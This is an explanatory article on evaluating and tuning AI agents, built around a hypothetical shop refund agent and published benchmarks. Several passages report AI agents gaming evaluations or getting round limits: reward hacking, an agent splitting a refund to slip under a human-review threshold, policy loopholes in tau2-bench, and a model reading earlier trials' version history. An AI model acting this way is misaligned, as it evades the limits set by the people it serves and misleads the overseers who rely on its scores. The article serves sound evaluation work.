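# Eval engineering: using evaluations to build and tune AI agents

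## What is eval engineering?

Eval engineering is the practice of building repeatable tests for AI agents, running them, and using the results to change the agents. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) describes an eval, short for evaluation, as a process in which a system receives tasks, a person or program checks its answers or actions, and the check produces a score.

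An agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works towards a goal over many steps. It calls tools, which are software for looking things up or changing them, and reacts to the results. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: the instructions, the tools, the code that controls the steps, and any checks on them. Testing an agent always tests the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car in various driving conditions. A bad score can therefore come from a weak model or a badly described tool, and a team can't tell which from the score alone.

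### The refund agent

An example makes most of the vocabulary easier to learn. Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods runs an agent that handles refunds. This example is based on a refund task that Anthropic sketches in its guide and on the retail part of *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), a set of customer-service tests that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents.

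The refund agent has five tools. It can look up an order, check a customer's identity, read the refund policy, issue a refund, and hand the conversation to a human. Under the policy, it must check identity first, refund only within 30 days of delivery, send the money to the original card, get a clear yes from the customer before issuing a refund, and pass any refund above $100 to a human. The shop could enforce some of these rules in code, for example by making the refund tool return an error for amounts above $100, and leave the rest to the model. Yao and colleagues did both. For instance, their tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but an airline agent has to work out how many bags the customer should pay for.

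A task is one test case, with defined inputs and criteria for success. In an example task, a customer ordered a kettle for $64 and a set of mugs for $18, and the parcel arrived 12 days ago. The kettle leaks, so the customer wants a refund for it but is keeping the mugs. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up with exactly one new refund, of $64, to the original card, and if the agent checked the customer's identity and got their confirmation before issuing it. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The conversation therefore differs from run to run, but the correct final state of the database stays the same.

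A trial is one attempt by the agent at one task. A trace is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and intermediate results. Suppose that in the first trial the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order, reads the policy, asks the customer to confirm, and then refunds the whole order. It tells the customer that the refund for the kettle is on its way. Anyone reading only the conversation would probably pass it. But the outcome is the state of the environment after the trial, not what the agent says it did. Here the agent refunded $82 for the whole order instead of refunding only the kettle, so the trial fails.

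A grader is the code, model or person that scores some aspect of a trial. For the kettle task, a few lines of code can compare the final database with the expected one. Code is poor at telling whether the agent explained itself clearly, so Anthropic's refund task adds an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader. It checks for empathy, a clear explanation, and answers based on the policy text. The task also includes checks on the trace that require the agent to verify identity, keep the refund to $100 or less, send a confirmation, and finish within ten turns.

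A grader that checks only outcomes would miss some of this. τ-bench scores a trial as r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the goal state exactly and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. If either factor is 0, the whole score is 0. Yao and colleagues concede that r = 1 does not guarantee a good trial, because an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the right state. In the shop's case, an agent that never checks identity would also pass if all the test customers were honest.

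The eval harness, which is separate from the agent's own harness, is the infrastructure that runs the tasks, records and grades them, and adds up the scores. It usually runs several trials per task, since a model can behave differently each time. Two measures summarise the result. If the agent passes the kettle task 75% of the time and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. The shop should care more about pass^3, because every customer with a leaking kettle expects a refund.

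### Two loops

The practice consists of two loops. In one, a team changes the agent until it scores better. In the other, the team changes the eval until its scores agree with skilled human judgment. The second loop is easier to overlook, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argues for it in his letter *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025). He observes that teams judge outputs by hand for too long because they think an eval requires a large up-front investment, perhaps 100 or 1,000 examples. He recommends starting with about five examples and a crude metric, then improving the eval. In one of his examples, a support agent has to call a refund tool and write the customer a suitable message. A team could begin by measuring only the tool call.

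Ng judges an eval by how it scores two versions of a system, A and B. If a skilled human judge finds that A works significantly better than B, A should score significantly higher. If A and B perform about equally well, their scores should be similar. If the scores break either rule, the eval is wrong and the team should fix it.

Two versions of the refund agent might both issue the right refund in 45 of 50 tasks, while version B also promises customers that the money will arrive tomorrow when it takes five days. The shop's head of support strongly prefers A, but the scores are tied, so the team adds a grader for the message. Scores can also differ when the two versions are equally good. If B writes "$64" and an overly strict text match expects "$64.00", B's score drops sharply.

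Flaws in an eval can distort scores by a large margin. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Among other faults, the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After repairs to the eval and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the eval repairs.

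Ng's test needs a judge whose verdicts are stable, and two experienced support managers may well disagree about what a good refusal sounds like. The test is also purely comparative. An eval could rank A above B correctly every time without showing whether A is fit to release. If a team runs both loops in parallel, as Ng suggests it might, it has to track which version of the eval produced each score. Once somebody has changed a grader, last week's 70% and this week's 78% are scores on different tests, and the team has to run the old agent through the new eval before comparing the two agents.

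### Once round the cycle

Together, the loops form a cycle that usually starts with failures. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends error analysis, which means reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of a system and listing the kinds of error and how often each occurs. Suppose the shop's team reads 60 traces and finds 18 failures: nine refunds for parcels that had arrived more than 30 days earlier, five wrong amounts, and four wrong promises about when the money would arrive.

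The team turns these into tasks and adds some routine requests and some that the agent should refuse, for a total of 70 tasks. It sets aside 20 as a held-out set, which it will use only to check the result, never for tuning. Then it runs one trial of each of the other 50, and 35 pass.

The team then reads the traces of the 15 failures to diagnose them. Some may turn out to be the grader's fault, and the team handles those in the second loop. Suppose most are genuine, and that in nearly all the late refunds the agent took the customer's word for when the parcel arrived, because the order-lookup tool returns no delivery date. The team changes the harness so that the tool returns one. The team could instead have tried fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) for a particular use, but fine-tuning is poorly suited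 to supplying a missing date.

On the second run, 41 tasks pass, a net gain of six. Eight tasks went from fail to pass, and two went from pass to fail. Rerunning the old version would also change some results, so part of the gain may be luck. If the held-out tasks improve as well, the team releases the new version and watches real conversations for failures that no task covers. The team turns those failures into the tasks for the next round.

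After a few rounds, the team will have capability evals to guide improvement and regression evals to detect when a change breaks something. The agent mostly fails the capability evals at first, but already passes the regression evals. Repeated rounds also give the agent more chances for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, if a grader counts every handover to a human as a pass, tuning can produce an agent that hands over everything.

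According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, public guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, roughly follows this pattern. Ge, Feng and colleagues think the guidance leaves unclear how a goal like "handle refunds" becomes a set of requirements that reflects what everyone with a stake in the system needs. Anthropic argues that writing evals resolves much of this uncertainty, since two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an edge case differently, and writing a task makes them settle it. That seems right for the engineers, but the shop's accountants and lawyers will benefit less unless somebody shows them the tasks.

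### Where the name comes from

The word "evals" comes from research on models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published its testing software as OpenAI Evals. TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023) quoted the company on using the software to find shortcomings in its models and prevent regressions. An OpenAI tutorial describes an eval in that framework as a dataset plus an "eval class" in a configuration file. In AI safety, evals were also meant to guide decisions about training. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models are capable of, wrote of "evals-based governance" in a job posting, *Engineering Lead*. Under this approach, a laboratory could commit that once its models reached some level of capability, it would not train a larger one until it had met a matching safety threshold. Anthropic has similarly advertised for research engineers to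 build model evaluations that inform its decisions about training.

As companies built products on the models, they began using the word "eval" too. OpenAI's 2025 primer distinguishes "frontier evals", which measure its models across different domains, from "contextual evals", which measure performance inside one organisation's product or workflow. The refund tasks are a contextual eval. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* warns developers that the word also covers public benchmarks and standard numerical scores for text, then turns to the tests developers write for their own applications.

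AI labs tend to call this work eval-driven development. The phrase echoes test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) credits earlier research with extending the principle to continuous evaluation throughout a system's life. Anthropic recommends building evals for a planned capability before agents can manage it. OpenAI advises developers to write narrow tests at every stage, and its *Eval-Driven System Design* works through the example of a system that checks expense receipts.

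"Eval engineering" has a more commercial history. Around the end of 2025 Vikram Chatterji, chief executive of the evaluation-software company Galileo, went on the podcast Chain of Thought to talk about "eval engineering, as we call it now", and predicted that "eval engineer" would become a common role. Galileo was sponsoring the show, and its host had recently left a job there. By May 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Eval engineering* (2026) was reporting it as the vendors' name for building systems that check other agents. Cisco has since bought Galileo, and Splunk, its data-monitoring business, now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Another vendor has its own version of the term in Future AGI's *What is Evals Engineering?*

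### The label and the job

The vendors' definition is wider than testing. Bhavsar (2026), in *What is Eval Engineering?*, written for Galileo, defines the discipline as building evaluation systems that "govern AI behavior at scale". The evals run on all live traffic, and an output that fails never reaches the user. Splunk has republished this definition nearly word for word, again under Bhavsar's name, in *What Is Eval Engineering?*

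Bhavsar opens with a refund dispute. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline's policy required customers to request the discount before travel, and a tribunal made the airline pay $812. A live filter might have stopped that answer, and a test task about bereavement fares might have caught the problem before release.

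The wide definition also fits what Galileo sells. SiliconANGLE singled the company out for checking all traffic when competitors check only a sample. Checking live traffic is a real engineering problem, but Bhavsar gives no measurements to support larger claims, such as that evals will be more valuable than a company's code. Those claims are best read as marketing.

Employers hire people for this work, mostly under other titles, and the job posts below all describe the two loops. The closest match to the refund agent is OpenAI's *Backend Software Engineer (Evals)*, on the team that automates the company's own customer support. The engineer builds the eval pipelines, reference datasets, regression monitoring and feedback loops that improve the support system, for $266,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. Fieldguide, an audit-software firm, offers $170,000 to $220,000 for an *AI Engineer, Quality*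 who is "100% focused" on evaluation. That engineer will turn production failures into eval cases and make it possible to test any new model on all critical workflows within hours. Distyl AI's post for an *AI Engineer, Evaluation* lists test cases, regression suites and LLM graders under "Evaluation-Driven Development". Context's *Software Engineer, Evals* role includes turning customers' corrections into labelled failures, and Docket AI wants an "AI Evals Engineer" to add automated evals to its release process.

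Braintrust, a tool vendor, uses the exact job title "Eval Engineer." The job described in *Eval Engineer* is to compare new models and agents using Braintrust's own software and publish the results as technical posts and courses, so it is part engineering and part promotion.

Husain and Shankar (2026), who prefer the name "AI product evals", complain in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* that eval software pushes teams towards generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. They teach a course on the subject, so they have a commercial interest too. In the abstract of a talk for the software conference QCon AI, *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running* (2026), Emrick Donadei, who evaluates agent harnesses at Google DeepMind, calls the daily work of evals toil and says the hard part is keeping the practice going after the engineer who set it up moves on.

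## How does evaluating an agent differ from testing ordinary software?

Eval engineering borrows a good deal from automated software testing, which programmers have done for decades. Programmers' basic tool is the unit test, a few lines of code that call one function with a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. The kitchen shop needs unit tests for its refund function, the ordinary code behind the agent's refund tool. One test calls the function with $64 for the kettle and checks that the database gains one $64 refund to the original card. Another calls it with $100.01 and checks that it returns an error, because a human has to handle refunds above $100.

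In the trial where the agent refunded $82 for the whole order, the refund function correctly carried out a valid request, so every unit test would still pass. The eval detects the agent's mistake because it runs the whole conversation and then inspects the database. But if a programmer wrote the limit so that the function wrongly rejects refunds of exactly $100, a unit test at that boundary would find the bug, while the eval would miss it unless a task involved a $100 refund.

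| Fault | Unit tests of the refund function | Eval of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The function rejects a refund of exactly $100 | Detect it, if one test uses $100 | Detects it only if a task involves $100 |
| The agent refunds $82 instead of $64 | Cannot detect it, since $82 is a valid amount | Detects it in the final database |
| The tool's description tells the model to give amounts in cents | Cannot detect it, since they never use the description | Probably detects it, since the amounts come out wrong |
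| A new model stops asking customers to confirm | Cannot detect it | Detects it if a grader checks the trace |

Agent developers mostly test the code around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, under 5% went to the part that the model drives, and prompts appeared in only about 1% of tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) also found that conventional tests dominate. These tests are still useful because many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, such as code that parses a tool's arguments incorrectly.

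### Same input, different result

A unit test normally gives the same result until somebody changes the code. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it both passes and fails on unchanged code, and they treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Flakiness is normal in tests of agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that when such a test fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, random sampling or a problem in the environment.

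This undermines the usual rule that new code may go live only if every test passes. Suppose the refund agent passes each of 50 tasks 95% of the time, independently. The chance that it passes all 50 in one run is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the rule would block this fairly good agent about 92% of the time. The blog post *Building an internal agent* describes the same difficulty. The results were informative when all the evals passed or all failed, but most runs fell in between, so the team used them as guidance and could not rely on them to block a change.

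The post suggests, somewhat apologetically, retrying failed evals and accepting one success in three tries. That would make the rule usable, but it effectively scores the agent by pass@3, which hides intermittent failures. For refunds, the shop would do better to run several trials of each task and set a minimum pass rate. A later section covers the statistics of choosing the number of trials.

A unit test costs almost nothing to repeat, but each trial of an agent needs many paid calls to a model, and often more to simulate the customer. If each trial cost the shop 50 cents, three trials of each of its 50 tasks would cost $75. That is affordable before a release but adds up if the team repeats it after every small edit.

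*Agents are users, so your software needs evals*, from the web hosting company Vercel, therefore sorts tests by how many model calls they need. Deterministic tests need none, an eval of a single decision needs one, and an eval of a whole task needs two or more. Vercel advises using the cheapest kind that can catch the problem. For the shop, unit tests would check the $100 limit, single-call evals would check whether the agent looks up the order before replying, and full conversations would check whether the customer gets the right refund.

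### Who knows the right answer?

A test needs a way to decide whether a result is correct. Software researchers call this a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect.

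Their survey sorts research on the problem into four groups, and all four have a counterpart in the refund agent:

- A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the system should do. The shop can turn the refund policy into checks on the database.
- A derived oracle comes from some other source, such as an earlier version of the system. The shop can compare the new agent's refunds with the old agent's.
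- An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task, because some faults are obvious, such as a crash or an agent that repeats the same tool call forever.
- Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge, such as the shop's head of support.

Barr and colleagues also define two ways an oracle can go wrong. It is unsound if it accepts an incorrect run, and incomplete if it rejects a correct one. A grader that compares only the final database is unsound because it accepts a refund the customer never confirmed. A text match that accepts "$64.00" but rejects "$64" is incomplete. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

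It can also be hard to tell whether ordinary software has produced the correct output. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles, the means of judging whether a test passed, as heuristics that are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision. Still, a programmer testing a refund function can usually write down the one right result. For an agent, correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", as Huo and colleagues put it, because many different responses to the same request may be acceptable.

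### A better answer than the task's author foresaw

In the best-known failure of an oracle for agents, a benchmark scored a solution by Claude Opus 4.5 as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The benchmark, τ²-bench, is the successor to τ-bench and includes an airline whose policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings. In one task, a distressed customer wants to move such a flight, and the agent passes only if it refuses. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin class and let passengers in higher classes change their flights. It planned to upgrade the customer for a fee and then move the flight by two days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

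The solution was better for the customer, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody can change them might well agree with the grade. Anthropic is more guarded in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and reports another workaround in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. The behaviour disappeared when testers reworded the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification.

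The refund agent could similarly respond to a customer who wants $120 back by issuing two refunds of $60, each below the limit that requires a human. The shop would not consider this creative problem-solving. Tests for an ordinary refund function only have to cover what it was written to do, because it can't devise a way around its specification. An agent's tasks also have to define what counts as success when the agent does something nobody planned.

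The faulty tasks also distorted comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the policy loopholes and several other faults, the scores were 87.8% and 77.4%, so the faults had hidden a gap of about ten points. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models. But it submitted the corrections to the benchmark's maintainers, and τ³-bench, the later edition of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, includes fixes from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon.

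### Capability and regression evals

If a unit test fails, something is wrong, so a healthy program passes all its unit tests. An eval has no such natural target, and a perfect score can even be a bad sign. According to the evaluation site that hosts *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. The site's page for the cleaned-up version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, notes that some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent could score 100% on the original tasks only by breaking the rules wherever the answer key does. Fixing 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, raised one agent's score by 12.1%.

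The right target pass rate also depends on what the eval is for. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate, and a regression eval should stay close to 100%. Anthropic describes how tasks "graduate" from capability evals to regression evals once the agent passes them reliably.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle orders that arrived in several parcels, where the 30 days run separately for each item. The team writes 20 such tasks, and the agent passes four. Over the following weeks, the team improves the order-lookup tool and the instructions until the agent passes 19 of the 20 in nearly every trial. Those 19 tasks join the regression suite, which the team runs whenever it changes the agent. The team should also check the remaining task for errors, because Anthropic has found that, with leading models, a task that fails every one of many trials is more often broken than too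 hard.

After graduation, the agent passes each task nearly every time, so two failures in three trials are a reason to stop a release. When it passed only four tasks in 20, the team learned little from another failed trial. The team also can't use the graduated suite to measure improvement, because the agent already passes it. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its short coding evals did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo built a new eval to measure them.

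### From a failure to its cause

A failing unit test usually leads a programmer to a particular piece of code. Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the root cause of a language model's failure may lie among billions of parameters, trained on data the developer has never seen. The developer can adjust the prompt, filter the outputs or retrain the model, but the failure alone does not show which will work.

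The $82 refund has several plausible causes. The lookup tool might list the order total above the item prices, the refund tool's description might mention "the order amount", or the model might have failed to account for what the customer was keeping. The trace shows that the agent requested $82, but not why. Ge and colleagues therefore separate the search for a failure within a trace from the search for a defect in the source code. The team can find the failure by reading the trace, but to confirm its cause, they usually have to change something and run the task again.

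Errors are harder to locate in longer tasks. Huo and colleagues describe traces of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step where the error occurred.

### Changes that nobody on the team made

With ordinary software, a company can usually keep a copy of the version of outside code it has tested, but it cannot keep a copy of a model it rents over the internet. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5, from August 2025, on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires the model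 it is based on. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running, and a company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines avoids the problem.

When a provider retires the model behind the shop's agent, the agent changes even though nobody has touched its instructions or code. The new model might apply "refund within 30 days" more strictly or skip confirmation. The unit tests would all still pass because the refund function is the same. The team therefore needs its regression evals during the notice period. Anthropic claims that teams with evals can upgrade in days, while others spend weeks on testing.

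A team may also be forced to change its eval. If the simulated customer or an LLM judge runs on a model that is retired, the team has to replace that model too, and scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Eval software can also be discontinued. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and pointed users to Promptfoo, another product. Teams that keep their tasks, graders and results in their own files are less exposed to such shutdowns.

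### What carries over

Version control, the practice of recording every change to a set of files, works for agents as it does for ordinary software, but it has to cover more than the code. A team also has to record the instructions, tool descriptions, model version, tasks and graders, since a change to any of them can change the score. Continuous integration, in which a server runs checks whenever somebody proposes a change, also works for agents. *Building an internal agent* describes a team that runs its evals this way, alongside its unit tests.

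Programmers also isolate tests from one another, so that files or data left by one test cannot affect the next. An agent can find answers in what earlier trials left behind. Anthropic found that in some internal evals Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous trials. The shop should therefore restore its test database before every trial, or the agent may find a kettle refund that an earlier trial already issued.

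Developers can also replace the model with prewritten replies, so that the rest of the agent behaves the same way every time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such replies with recorded traces and automatic checks. For instance, a prewritten reply could request a $120 refund, and the test would check that the harness passes the case to a human. The method cannot show whether a real model would make that request. The paper's evidence is qualitative and comes from case studies.

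Test coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute, is hard to apply to agents. The shop could easily reach 100% coverage for the refund function, but Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted equivalent. Possible measures include the variety of tool sequences or customer requests in the tasks, but for now teams rely on their own judgment about when they have tested enough.

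### Testing without an answer key

Two older approaches to the oracle problem suit agents well because neither needs a correct answer for each input. In one, property-based testing, a tester states a rule that must hold for every input and generates many inputs to look for violations. The shop could require that refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid, and that no refund precedes an identity check. The tester can then generate thousands of orders and complaints without working out the right refund for any of them.

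Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, compares the results of related inputs. A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know whether and how it should change when the input does. Terragni writes such a rule as R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that if relation R_i holds between two inputs, relation R_o must hold between their outputs. For example, if x₁ = −x₂, then x₁² = x₂². For the refund agent, a reworded complaint about the kettle should lead to the same refund, and changing the delivery date from 12 days ago to 40 days ago should lead to a refusal.

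Terragni's group collected 191 of these relations for language tasks, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors. In other cases the rewording had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

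Agents add another source of false alarms because their results can vary between identical trials. If the refund agent passes the kettle task 75% of the time, two independent trials with the same wording will have different outcomes 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of the time. A single pair of trials is weak evidence of whether a rewording matters, so the shop has to compare pass rates over many trials of each version. Terragni recommends monitoring the failure rate for changes over time, which partly avoids this problem.

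Before agents existed, machine-learning researchers usually evaluated a model on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset from 1994, and reported the share it got right. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) cites two well-known attempts to go beyond this method. DeepXplore (2017) gave the same image to several neural networks built for the same job and treated disagreement as a sign of error. CheckList tested language models with small, deliberate changes to the input, much as metamorphic testing does. Both mostly dealt with models that give one output for one input, whereas an agent changes its environment at each step and then reacts to the result.

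### Tests or measurements?

Some engineers see nothing fundamentally new in evaluating agents. *Evals need to be end-2-end* (Pacheco, 2026) groups evals with unit tests, stress tests and live-system monitoring, and concludes that they are all tests. Much of this section supports that view. Programmers dealt with flaky tests, weak oracles and unreliable outside suppliers long before they worked with language models.

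El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue instead that evaluation is a form of metrology, the science of measurement. They treat an eval as an instrument whose reading depends on the prompt format, the model settings and the environment as well as on the agent. They also count variation between runs as a finding, since an agent that succeeds only intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks good. They accept the comparison with unit tests only for checking that a change has not broken anything.

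That exception seems about right, and it suggests that regression evals are close to tests while capability evals are closer to experiments. But even a regression eval cannot guarantee that the agent will follow a rule, whereas code can enforce it. If the agent never tries to refund more than $100 in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A limit inside the refund function stops every such attempt, and a unit test can check the limit. The shop should put the rules it can state exactly into code and use evals to measure the remaining behaviour.

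Eval harnesses need tests of their own but seldom get them. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an example in τ-bench. Its scoring code works out the correct final database by resetting the database and running the reference solution, then leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's harness scored each conversation again afterwards, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

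Across 4,320 trials, the reported success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. Individual agents dropped by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. Chen then used a method from software testing, planting defects in the scoring software to see whether automatic checks would detect them. The checks caught 56 of 63 defects, but none could detect a grader that was too lenient about numbers.

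## How are the tasks and the test environment built?

The first tasks in an eval usually come from observed failures, which teams find through error analysis. Husain and Shankar have published instructions that teach coding agents to help with this work. If a team has traces but has never studied them, the instructions call for error analysis before choosing any metric. A person still reads the traces, while the coding agent builds an app for reviewing them, helps pick a varied sample, and sorts the reviewer's notes into failure types.

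### Error analysis, step by step

The refund agent's 60 traces, with their 18 failures, show how the steps fit together. All the figures are invented.

The team draws 40 of the traces at random and picks the other 20 for variety, including long conversations, refusals, handovers to a human and orders with many items. Nine of the 40 random traces contain a failure, so the agent probably fails in roughly 23% of conversations. Nine of the 20 hand-picked traces also contain a failure, but the team can't use them to estimate the failure rate because it deliberately chose awkward cases. It included them to find kinds of failure that a small random sample would miss.

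Somebody who knows the refund policy then reads each trace from the top and notes the first thing that went wrong. In one conversation, a customer says a parcel came "last week". The agent believes it, refunds a parcel that arrived 41 days ago, which the policy doesn't allow, and sends a confirmation. The reader notes only that the agent didn't check the date, because the other errors follow from that. If the reader counted every later error, one early mistake could appear three or four times in the totals. But the reader also leaves out unrelated later mistakes, such as a wrong promise about when the money will arrive, until the team has fixed the earlier one and read a new batch of traces.

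Next, the team sorts the 18 notes into groups. "Believed the customer's date" and "never asked when the parcel came" both go under late refunds, while "refunded the whole order" and "ignored the discount code" go under wrong amounts. The group names should describe what the trace shows and leave out guesses about the cause, which the team has to test separately. The team then counts the notes in each group and roughly estimates the group's cost.

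| Failure type (invented figures) | Random traces (40) | Hand-picked traces (20) | Total | Assumed cost of each | Cost in these traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after the 30-day limit | 5 | 4 | 9 | $50 | $450 |
| Wrong refund amount | 2 | 3 | 5 | $18 | $90 |
| Wrong promise about timing | 2 | 2 | 4 | $5 | $20 |

Late refunds make up half of the failures but about 80% of the cost, so the team writes most of its new tasks about them. It should also write a few about expensive failures that don't appear in the sample. None of the 60 traces contains a refund to an impostor, but a failure that affects 2% of conversations has a 45% chance of not appearing in 40 random traces.

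A large company can't read all its traces this way. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a write-up of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, suggests using a small, cheap model to search the rest. The model can group similar traces, flag unusual sequences of tool calls, and find cases where the agent succeeded in a suspicious way, which customers would rarely report because they got what they wanted. Arize sells software for storing and searching traces, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the division of labour is sensible. Experts label a small set by hand, and the team checks the model against those labels before using it on thousands more.

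### Rules for a good task

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks because the remaining improvements are smaller. Before the agent has users, the team can start from the checks it already does by hand for each release. Once the agent has users, the team can draw tasks from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most.

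The team can also borrow its format from a public benchmark. Arize reports that Buleandra advises teams to "just copy the shape of the eval" and replace the contents. For the shop, the obvious benchmark to copy is τ-bench.

Two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good task. Suppose a customer wants a refund because the kettle is noisier than expected. The head of support would give the refund, the accountant would not, and the policy doesn't mention noise. If this task goes into the eval, the agent's score depends partly on who wrote the expected answer. The shop has to settle the policy first or leave the task out.

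This rule applies only to the verdict, so the customer's request can still be vague. Real customers write messages like "my order is broken, sort it out", and an eval made only of clear requests would overstate how well the agent handles real ones. Both experts can still agree that the agent should ask which item is broken before refunding anything.

The agent also needs a way to learn every requirement the grader checks. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench that found a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. The shop's grader would have the same problem if it required a reason code on every refund but neither the policy nor the tool description mentioned one.

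Each task should come with a reference solution, a known way of completing it that passes all the graders. This shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. The shop's team discovered that the order lookup doesn't return a delivery date only by reading the traces of failed trials. An engineer writing a reference solution for a late refund would have noticed this sooner, because they would have had to find the delivery date using only the agent's tools.

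Even widely used benchmarks break these rules. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, are broken. A team with only 50 tasks can have a second person attempt each one.

Finally, the eval has to include cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. Anthropic learned this when it built evals for web search in its Claude chatbot. If the tasks only check that the model searches when it should, tuning can produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore wrote some queries that need a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the instructions and the eval many times to get the balance right.

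The same thing would happen with refunds. If a refund were due in all 50 tasks, an agent that paid everybody the right amount would score 100% without ever applying the policy. If 25 of the tasks called for a refusal instead, the same agent would score 50%. The shop also needs some tasks that should be handed over to a human and some that should not.

Near misses make such tasks harder. In Vercel's worked example, an agent has to order a large iced latte, ready by 9:00, for under $8 including tip. One café's ice machine is down, another can't have the drink ready until 9:20, and a third lists it at $7.50 but charges $9.27 after tax and tip. An agent that compares only menu prices will order from the wrong place. Similarly, the shop could give a test customer two identical kettles, delivered 12 and 41 days ago, with only the older one leaking.

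### Tasks that a model writes

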